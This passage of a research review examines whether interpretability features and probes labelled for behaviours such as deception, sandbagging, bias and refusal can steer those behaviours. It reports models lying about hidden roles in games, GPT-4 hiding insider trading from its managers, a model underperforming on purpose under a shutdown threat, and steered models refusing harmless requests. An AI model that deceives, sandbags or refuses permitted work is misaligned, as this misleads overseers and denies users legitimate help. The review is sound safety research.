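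The variation could still be too slight to be useful. Guo and colleagues also estimated how well the activation's component along a feature's direction could be predicted from its other components. Their median figures imply that about 99 per cent of that component's variance was predictable, so real features are close to the case in which x₁ always equals x₂. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats steering as a similar identification problem. It cites proofs that sufficiently diverse settings can reveal causes, but only under assumptions about the system's structure.

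The effect of an intervention can still be known, because the proposition concerns only what can be learned from activations and outputs. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation used in training, and obtain the attribution directly. The result is a serious obstacle only for someone who has records of activations but no access to the model, or who has access but doesn't compute the gradient.

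### How a probe's prediction goes wrong

A correlation doesn't by itself predict how much an intervention will change the output. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues fit a line to the output against the activation's component along the feature's direction. They multiply its slope, the probe coefficient, by the average amount the edit changes that component. They call the result the probe-implied change, ρ, and prove that its distance from the attribution always splits into three terms:

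ρ − α = s + c − e

| Term | The probe's mistake | Small example | ρ | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s, the Stein residual | It uses the slope between prompts instead of the slope at each prompt | x is −1 or 1, the output is x³, and steering adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| c, the omitted-variable term | It credits the feature with the effect of something that moves with it | x₁ = x₂, the output is x₂, and steering adds 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
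| e, the edit–gradient covariance | It multiplies the average edit by the average sensitivity, although the two vary together | x is 0 or 2, the output is x²/4, and ablation sets x to 0 | −½ | −1 |

In the x³ example, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The omitted-variable term, which is well known from regression, is the problem in the two-number model. The covariance e is zero for steering because the edit is the same on every prompt. It can be large for ablation, where the edit is large on the few prompts that activate the feature and zero on the rest.

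The ablation example also shows that attribution can overestimate an effect. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one prompt and changes nothing on the other, so the true average effect is −½, as the probe predicted. The attribution is twice as large because it applies the gradient at x = 2 to the whole change, but the curve flattens as x falls to 0.

### Tests on four models

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether attribution does better in practice. Guo and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one published SAE for each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and adding numbers. The researchers selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

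In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by how much they help to predict the output, selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. Neither ablation changed the model's top answer. Gradient-based estimates were close to the measured size of both effects. The researchers chose this case after seeing their overall results, using a rule that admitted only cases favourable to attribution, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

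In the steering test, which covered more features, Guo and colleagues took the ten features with the largest probe coefficients for each task and steered along each by a small amount. Depending on the model, the coefficient was typically about 130 to 400 times the measured effect per unit of steering, and it had the wrong sign for 21 to 50 per cent of the features. (For features selected by FDFI, which doesn't favour large coefficients, the coefficient was roughly 20 to 35 times the attribution.) The attribution was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was in all 380 cases.

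That perfect record is unsurprising, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of one per cent. Attribution was less reliable for larger steps. When the added amount equalled the feature's highest observed activity, the attribution still had the right sign in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. At five times that amount, it was off by more than half for between 39 and 74 per cent of features, depending on the model and on how the researchers had selected the features. Steering sometimes needs still higher strengths, and the effect there can only be found by running the intervention.

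For single-feature ablations, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe did worse than chance because a prediction of no change counted as wrong and the probe used only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicted no change whenever the feature was inactive on that token, even if the feature was active on earlier tokens and had a real effect. In a further analysis, Guo and colleagues averaged over all the prompt's tokens, which removed most of this problem. The predicted changes were still typically 3 to 18 times the attribution, and they had the opposite sign for 16 to 54 per cent of features.

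Attribution also selected different features. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features in several ways and ablated them on prompts not used to compute the attribution scores. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was too uncertain to establish a difference. Developers don't always want a larger effect, and these experiments measured changes in the probability of short answers, not whether a model became more honest or refused the right requests.

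### Shared causes and by-products

The omitted-variable term can show that something else varies with a feature, but not why. One possible reason is a shared cause. For example, a model might deceive more often when a prompt asks it to play a character, and one of its features might be active on such prompts. That feature would track deception well, but suppressing it might change nothing, because the request to play a character can still affect the answer through other features.

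Labels that come from comparing two sets of texts are especially likely to have this problem, because the feature may track some other difference between the sets, such as format or wording. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent cases. In one, accurate probes for a model's mode of reasoning had picked up the format of the task. In the other, SAE features selected as "reasoning" features often reflected particular words.

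A feature can also be a by-product of the model's decision rather than a cause of it. If an early layer determines the answer and several later features merely reflect it, each will predict the answer almost perfectly, but removing one won't change the answer.

Tiwari and colleagues looked for features of this kind in a probe for truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A known truth direction w separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each feature's direction dᵢ aligned with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the answer was to the feature, the average of |∂m/∂fᵢ|, where m = logit("True") − logit("False"). Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then ablated sets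 of 16 features and measured both the model's answers and the probe's output.

| Features ablated | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Selected by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most aligned features moved the probe's output about three times as much as the features that ranked high on both alignment and activity, but flipped only half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the most aligned features act mainly as readouts. This is consistent with the features being by-products of an answer that was already determined, but doesn't establish it, because the alignment ranking also ignores how active a feature is. Ablating a feature that points along w but is nearly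 always at zero changes little. Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, and ablating the features selected by both alignment and activity flipped almost as many. So the direction did influence the answers, and the error was choosing features by geometry alone.

The poor result for sensitivity need not contradict Guo and colleagues, whose method also relies on gradients. The sensitivity ranking measures a feature's effect per unit of activity, whereas the attribution of an ablation multiplies that effect by the amount of activity the ablation removes. A feature can be very sensitive but inactive on the prompts that matter, so ablating it there has no effect.

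The successful ablations did not make the model honest either. In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 features that were high on both rankings flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features partly controlled which word the model gave, but a developer who relied on the label "truth" could have thought they controlled whether the model told the truth. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

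### Several features doing one job

Features that do the same job can behave like the inputs to an OR gate, so that removing one alone has little effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chat model's assistant persona and its other characters, reports that in a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour it was already known to be tied to. The researchers attribute such failures to information that is split or duplicated across features. This differs from the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found, in which later layers respond to the damage, because the duplicates are active from the start.

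*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found something similar in recurrent networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read task variables from the network's internal state, but removing the directions they had found changed performance little. Removing SAE features did more damage, but removing the most active ones was no worse than removing the same number at random. Ranking features by activity therefore did not identify a small set responsible for the solution, and there may be no such set.

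One remedy is to ablate related features as a group. A successful test then supports a claim about the group, but gives no reason to think that any single member would work as a control. Steering can avoid the problem of duplicate features, since a strong enough push along one direction may change the output despite them. For that reason, *Many Are My Names* steered each feature in both directions instead of ablating it.

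### Features that recognise and features that write

A feature may also recognise its concept correctly but have almost no influence on what the model writes about it. This is possible in an SAE because the encoder works as a detector and the decoder as a generator, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes them.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature a score for each role. Both scores start from a list L of the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly. They find these tokens with the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into logits.

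For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token where it peaks in each. The score is the share of those peak tokens that appear in L:

S_in = (number of peak tokens in L) / (number of peak tokens)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer strongly with the feature. They then take the token in L that the model ranks highest as its next word. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of N tokens, then

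P = (1 − r/N) · p

S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Its input score is high because it is active on the word "primary" and its list L consists of variants of that word. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". The feature represented the word the model had just read, and later layers used it to predict a likely continuation. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

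Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third. Very few features scored high on both, and even those often steered oddly. For example, a feature for "contact" produced sentences full of "lenses".

Filtering features by output score improved steering. Without the filter, a steered text of up to 20 tokens contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Among features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. The filter also helped within the later layers alone, so it does more than pick out late features. The test is partly circular because the filter and the measure of success both count tokens from the same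 list.

A test on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions, avoids this. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published SAE scores, from 0.19 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.14 to 0.47 at layer 31. But their own run without any filter scored 0.29 and 0.39, so filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

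A high output score is good evidence that steering with a feature will promote certain words, but a low score is harder to interpret, particularly in the middle layers, where most features score low on both measures. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how such features may affect attention, by changing which earlier text a token's position attends to or how much attention that position receives from later ones. A feature like this could have a precise role in the computation without matching any recognisable word in the input or output. The copying features that Hoang and colleagues studied may be of this kind.

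### Labels written from outputs

If labels mislead because they describe only a feature's inputs, one remedy is to base them on its effect on the model's outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. VocabProj applies the logit lens to a feature's direction and gives a language model the 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed tokens to summarise. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random excerpts, records which tokens' logits change most on average, and has a language model summarise those tokens. Only TokenChange intervenes on the model's activations. VocabProj uses the model's weights and assumes that later layers won't alter the feature's effect much, which may be why it does worse on features from early layers.

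Their opening example is a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes the concept of war when amplified. Both descriptions are correct, but someone who steered with the label "business competition" would not expect the output to shift toward war. Together, the descriptions suggest a better label, something like war as a metaphor, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

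Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels on both inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature was more active on the first five. For the output test, a judge received the label and three sets of texts, one written while the researchers amplified the feature and two while they amplified other features. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label, and guessing would succeed a third of the time. On residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, ordinary auto-labels passed the output test in 49 per cent of cases, VocabProj labels in 57 per cent and TokenChange labels in 55 per cent. The ordinary labels did better on the input test across all the models. Combining the methods worked best overall and, for this model, scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single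 method on both tests.

The improvement is modest, and even the better labels often failed to match the text that a feature produced. The researchers also compared input-based and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the remaining 46, the VocabProj label was either more general than the input-based label or described another aspect of the feature. These figures probably understate how often the two labels disagree across all features, since the sample left out every feature whose labels had failed a test.

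Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can describe only effects that show up as tokens in the model's vocabulary, which is the main limitation for safety work. A feature that promotes "lie", "fraud" and "trick" would get the output label "deception", but amplifying it might only make the model write about deception more often. A feature that made the model mislead its user could work entirely through ordinary words, so a list of the tokens it promotes might not reveal its effect.

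## Where have features labelled for a safety behaviour failed to control it?

Researchers have tried to use labelled features to stop models from lying, bring out abilities they are hiding, reduce social bias and make them refuse harmful requests. The attempts to stop lying failed most clearly, although they are among the least rigorous.

### Lying in a game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives a model an incentive to lie, in a test adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to get their own side elected. The model receives an invented transcript of five finished rounds, in which it holds the role of Fascist Leader, and has to give a candidate's speech in the sixth. Two other players have just demanded to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and an honest answer will probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying in speeches,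 but nobody enforces them, and the next president can pardon a liar.

All 38 models tested lied about their role at least once. The rates varied (Grok 3 lied in only two of ten runs), but each model had only 2 to 30 runs, so the individual rates are unreliable. The prompt opened with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win. As DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, the game is therefore not evidence that models lie unprompted, but it did produce clear lies for testing features.

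They first examined Gemma 2 with a published SAE, searching its auto-labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The deception features were also inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers.

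This resembles the hypothetical "deception" feature that detected stories about liars but missed the model's own lies. Two of the four labels name a kind of text (political speech or news), and nothing in a candidate's claim to be a Liberal marks it as false. A feature would activate on that lie only if it represented the conflict between the claim and the role assigned much earlier in the prompt. The SAE may contain such a feature under a label that a keyword search would miss.

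The steering test used Llama 3.3 70B and a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The dashboard's scale runs from −1, which suppresses a feature completely, to +1, which sets it to its maximum. DeLeeuw and colleagues hand-picked over 100 features with labels related to deception, scheming, concealment and identity. They renamed the Fascists and Liberals Slugs and Snails to keep politics out of the test. The model, cast as the Slug leader, kept claiming to be a Snail whichever deception-labelled feature they turned down. It lied with the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1. The model did stop mentioning bananas when they turned down a feature for bananas, so the dashboard itself was working.

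The banana comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it only requires a topic to disappear from the text. To stop the lie, steering has to change which of two ordinary words the model applies to itself while it goes on playing the game. A feature already known to change a decision would have been a fairer control. The test could also have missed moderate effects. If a feature reduced lying from every run to seven runs in ten, three runs would still all end in lies about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). DeLeeuw and colleagues report the steering results as observations and sample outputs, without rates, and call their findings preliminary.

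Their appendix also lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilt-laden admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

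A feature with a label about grammar brought out confessions, and no search for "honesty" would have found that feature. One feature labelled for deception did have some influence on lying, but in the unwanted direction. In other runs the model still lied, only in a different form, and changes to identity features often reduced the output to repeated fragments such as "I am". DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that features for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that switching them off disrupts both abilities. If so, some of the incoherent runs did remove the lie, but not in a way a developer could use.

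Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report a similar failure in *Among Us*, but with features that were active at the right times. They also used Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's features, in a text version of a game where two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being identified. They selected features by contrasting honest and dishonest answers to factual questions, then measured how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates. The feature labelled "The assistant should promote and embody honesty" reached an AUROC of 0.967, and the one labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" reached 0.851. When the researchers steered with the best features, the impostors behaved normally at low strengths and began to hallucinate at high ones. This evidence also consists of sample outputs, but it means that inactive features can't explain every failure to stop lying.

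The same experiment shows that a label's wording may reveal little about how well a feature detects deception. The feature labelled "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.182, so it was usually more active for the honest crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to people analysing deception, which crewmates do when they discuss whom to accuse.

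Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) had more success with features chosen in a different way. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, they studied Qwen3-4B using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The prompts gave the model a secret word, said that the word must stay hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They traced which features connected words like "hidden" to the output, and kept the 112 that flipped the model's answer when used for steering. Suppressing the ten that occurred most often made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept it hidden.

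Keeping a secret on instruction is an odd test of deception, because the model is doing what the system prompt asks. The intervention was also very strong. It changed a feature's value from x to x − 5x = −4x, whereas switching the feature off would have set it to 0. Amplifying the same ten features should have made the model more secretive, but it made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had previously kept it secret. A large change in either direction may simply stop the model from following the instruction.

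Control groups partly answer this objection. Suppressing only "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept it secret, compared with an average of 45.8 per cent for other pairs from the top ten. But every control came from the same set of 112 deception features, so the experiment can't show how often steering unrelated features equally strongly would have had the same effect. The results do suggest that selecting features by their effects works better than selecting them by their labels.

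### Hidden ability

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for example by a model that conceals dangerous knowledge so that its developers will release it. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a small 2025 study, tested whether steering could undo it. The study had found a feature of Llama 3.3 70B labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which sounds like a definition of sandbagging.

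They gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It normally answered 58.6 per cent correctly. When a system prompt warned that a competent model would be shut down and told it to get as many answers wrong as possible, its accuracy fell to 15.6 per cent. The authors then steered this underperforming model with 15 features, each at four strengths. Five had labels related to sandbagging, deception or testing, five were about expertise or accuracy, and five were unrelated. They measured success as

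recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means full recovery. The next table gives the best results, along with the accuracy that each recovery figure implies and the result to expect from random guessing among four options.

| Intervention | Recovery | Implied accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppress "Random selection probability word problems" | 26.3% | 26.9% |
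| Suppress "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability…" | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Amplify "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Tell the model that it is deployed and not under evaluation | 83.3% | 51.4% |
| Random guessing | 21.9% | 25.0% |

The best-performing feature was in the unrelated group. Overall, the related features did slightly better than the unrelated ones, but the paper calls the results mixed and suggests that steering may only have added noise.

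The comparison with guessing makes that suggestion more plausible. The model can score 15.6 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected by chance, only by recognising some of the right answers and avoiding them. Anything that disrupts this avoidance will push accuracy back towards 25 per cent without recovering any knowledge. All three steering results are within about 2.7 points of 25 per cent, the range in which pure guessing on 1,000 questions would fall 95 per cent of the time. A question-by-question comparison could settle the matter, because correct answers would be concentrated on questions the model normally gets right if steering had restored real knowledge, and scattered if the model was guessing.

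The added sentence about deployment did recover most of the lost accuracy, so the model could still access the knowledge. The authors don't expect that trick to work on a model that sandbags competently for its own reasons, and a model prompted to underperform may be a poor substitute for such a model. Their selection of features was also rather loose. The "related" group included a feature for testing and verification in software development, which has little connection to sandbagging beyond the word "testing".

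### Social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the most systematic early test of labelled features. It used Claude 3 Sonnet, which is several generations behind the company's current models. Earlier that year, Anthropic had shown that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made this model talk about the bridge. The later study steered the model with 29 features from an SAE with 34 million, and measured the effect on its answers to standard tests. Most of the 29 had labels related to bias, discrimination, neutrality or politics.

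Anthropic varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 on its own scale. For nearly all the features, accuracy on general-knowledge and medical questions held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example from outside this range. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse with "Gender bias awareness" amplified to strength 5, the model did so and added a comment about gender in nursing. At 12, it ignored the nurse and talked about women in elementary teaching.

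Raising the strength of the "bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5, within the usable range, increased the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent on BBQ, a multiple-choice test covering nine kinds of social bias. A developer who amplified the feature to make the model fairer would have made it score worse. Anthropic's explanation is that the automatic labels don't indicate the direction of a feature's effect. It's also possible that the steered model mentioned gender more often and that the test counted this as bias.

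The age-bias score rose too, by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. Political features had similar off-target effects. Amplifying a feature labelled "pro-life" increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. A feature for immigrants taking jobs, which seems far more relevant, changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 per cent.

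Some of the smaller off-target effects could be noise. The study estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, and 29 features with 11 kinds of bias give over 300 combinations to examine. An effect as large as the pro-life feature's is harder to dismiss, but it may not be a fault of the feature. Durmus and colleagues also tried plain instructions. Telling the model that it generally opposed abortion led it to choose anti-immigration answers 51.5 per cent of the time, against 16.3 per cent when they told it that it generally supported abortion rights. So the two positions seem to be linked inside the model, and either method of moving one will tend to move the other. (The instructions weren't well behaved either: "strongly" supporting abortion rights gave 40.9 per cent.)

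Amplifying "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance" tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories, as a developer would have hoped. At strength 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the age-bias score by 17 per cent and the disability score by 7 per cent, but the overall score by only about 3 per cent. Of the two features, only the neutrality one reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, and the reduction was slight. These labels may have been better guides to the effect because they describe a way of answering, whereas "gender bias awareness" describes a subject. That is a guess from a handful of features, and Anthropic only learned which labels to trust by measuring the effects.

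### Refusal

When steering fails to control refusal, it usually still changes the model's behaviour, but on the wrong requests or in the wrong way. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven groups of prompts that models decline for different reasons, from requests for help with crimes to questions with missing information. For each group, they found the ten SAE features whose activity best separated refused prompts from harmless prompts that the model answered, then steered along the average of those features' directions.

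The test used 100 prompts that a model ought to refuse and 100 that it ought to answer, chosen so that the unsteered model got half of each wrong. Stronger steering increased refusals of both kinds of prompt. Steering the features for help with crimes at the reported strength made Gemma-2-9B refuse all 100 prompts it should have refused, but also 97 of the 100 it should have answered. Llama did worse, refusing only 59 of the prompts it should have refused and 98 of those it should have answered, so its accuracy fell from 50 to 30.5 per cent. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects, so the selected ones were connected to refusal.

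The features distinguished harmful requests well when the researchers only observed them. Steering doesn't use that information, because it adds the same vector to every prompt, harmful or not. Joad and colleagues found that the choice of feature group mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as a moral objection or a curt statement of confusion. Refusal rates were similar across the eleven groups, and they attribute this to a core of features common to all of them, with more specialised ones around it.

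Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, met a different shortfall on requests that hide a harmful aim inside a plausible task. They wrote 900 of these and sorted the answers of Qwen3.5-4B-Base into four outcomes, in per cent:

| Intervention | Harmful answer | Explicit refusal | Other safe answer | Degenerate text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Random features | 90.4 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
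| Amplify refusal features | 65.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Steer with features chosen by correlation | 43.7 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| Suppress harm features and amplify refusal features | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 |

Amplifying refusal features, a method from earlier work, reduced harmful answers by 25 points but didn't increase explicit refusals. Most of the reduction came from degenerate text, so counting harmful answers alone would overstate the method's success. The correlation-based method produced more refusals, but a fifth of its outputs were also degenerate.

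Ding and colleagues' own method, in the last row, combines two interventions that they also tested separately. Suppressing the features that supported a harmful answer made such answers less common, but the model often gave a safe reply without declining the request. Amplifying refusal features, which they had chosen by a stricter comparison than the earlier method used, produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. The model needed both interventions, presumably because removing support for a harmful answer doesn't by itself produce a refusal.

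These figures favour the combined method for several reasons. Ding and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves and revised the requests until this model answered most of them harmfully. The model is also a base model, without the later training that teaches chat models to refuse, so its refusal features may have been unusually weak. When applied to every prompt, the combined method changed 26.4 per cent of outputs on harmless requests. A separate check that switched it on only for prompts that looked risky reduced this to 0.1 per cent, providing the selectivity that steering alone lacked in Joad and colleagues' experiments.

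*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a small model's refusals with its wrong answers and found that features good at detecting refusals did not necessarily produce them. The features that best separated the two were mostly markers of tone, such as official-sounding deference, polite phrasing and hedging, which was the strongest. Only one feature in the set, ranked fourth, wrote the opening word that carried the causal effect.

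A labelled feature may also fail because no single feature controls the behaviour. Swain and Dutta (2026) report in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that when a model has stopped refusing, restoring one safety feature rarely brings the refusal back. They conclude that refusal depends on several features.

### Four ways to fail

These failures have at least four possible explanations, and some cases support one of them much better than the others.

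| Explanation | Best evidence | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label: the feature has an effect, but not the one its name suggests | Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature, which raised bias scores | The test may count any emphasis on gender as bias |
| Wrong feature: it accompanies the behaviour, and another feature produces it | The hedging feature in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | One small model |
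| Too weak an intervention: the feature is relevant, but other influences outweigh it | Amplified refusal features in Ding and colleagues' tests, which left 65 per cent of answers harmful | A fifth of outputs were already degenerate, so more strength may not help |
| A behaviour spread over many features | Swain and Dutta's finding that restoring one feature rarely restores refusal | Refusal may not be typical of other behaviours |

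The failures in the lying experiments are harder to explain. On Gemma, the deception features were inactive during most of the lies, which suggests a wrong label or a wrong feature. On Llama, DeLeeuw and colleagues report only that the lying continued, which is consistent with all four explanations. A weak intervention is perhaps the least likely, because their scale already extended to complete suppression, and because higher strengths in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's game produced hallucination before honesty. Intervening on the three features together occasionally stopped the lie, which hints that the behaviour is spread across features, but the evidence is weak because the intervention also damaged coherence.

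The sandbagging study doesn't fit any row because its best results were no better than guessing, and a label can be wrong about a feature's effect only if the feature has a specific effect. The study would need to show that steering with the "intentional misrepresentation" feature does something that an equally large random disturbance doesn't before it makes sense to ask why the feature failed to restore the model's knowledge.

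## Can a near-perfect detector be used to correct the behaviour?

A probe's direction has no written label that could mislead anyone. If misleading labels were the main obstacle to control, steering along a very accurate probe's direction should correct the model's behaviour. Three studies from 2026 report that correction falls far short of detection, but none of them steered with a near-perfect detector. A fourth study did, and it gives the clearest evidence that accurate detection does not guarantee control.

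### Missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied medical triage, where a model must identify patients who need urgent attention. They used 400 short cases, 200 invented by a physician and 200 taken from real messages by patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of these when asked to assess each case, a sensitivity of 45 per cent. A probe trained on the same model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

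Basu and colleagues subtract the model's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it does. The two aren't comparable, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, whereas sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. The probe's accuracy allows a better comparison. It was 96.25 per cent, or 15 errors in 400 cases, so even if every error was a missed hazard, the probe caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90 per cent.

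The model's measured sensitivity of 45 per cent is probably too low, however. A program counted a hazard as flagged only if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor". It often missed answers that told a care coordinator to contact the patient's provider. A refined version of the program put the sensitivity at 73 per cent, which suggests that the model had flagged about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed.

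The probe's score may also depend heavily on writing style. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that could only tell the physician's writing from real messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better than that, but it already scored 0.96 at the model's first layer, where little processing has taken place. Basu and colleagues report its score only for the two sources combined.

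The researchers tried four ways of using the internal signal to improve answers. The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts whose values a user can overwrite. The other three used Qwen. In one of these, they trained an SAE on layer 14 and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average values on the hazards the model had flagged.

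The remaining two methods were nearly the same, although the paper calls one activation patching and the other steering with a "truthfulness separator vector". Both subtract the average activation on missed hazards from the average on flagged ones and add the resulting direction at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control (corrected; lost) |
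| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set hazard concepts to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85; 29 of 47 |
| Clamp 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79; 0 of 65 |
| Flagged-minus-missed vector, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None reported |
| Same vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Flagged-minus-missed vector, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79; 7 of 65 |
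| Same vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run at this strength |

The Steerling row, which covers only the physician's cases, may show little more than sampling noise. The best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which should make detection worse, and the control, which used random concepts, corrected more misses. Over 99.9 per cent of all concept values were already below 0.01, so setting 20 of them to zero should hardly matter, yet more than half of the correct detections disappeared. The baseline answers were sampled randomly from the model's predictions, and the steered answers apparently were too. A model that flagged a random 36 per cent of hazards on each run, regardless of the case, would "correct" 36 per cent of its misses and "lose" 64 per cent of its detections. The control's figures were similar, at 31 and 62 per cent.

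Basu and colleagues got their best result with the vector at layer 23. At strength 10, the highest they tested, it corrected 24 per cent of the missed hazards but lost 6 per cent of the correct detections, a net gain of 15 detections. They ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. At half the strength, the vector made a net gain of 10, while a random direction corrected 3 misses and lost 9 detections, so the gain probably comes from the vector's specific direction. The vector's net gain grew between the two strengths, so stronger steering might have corrected more.

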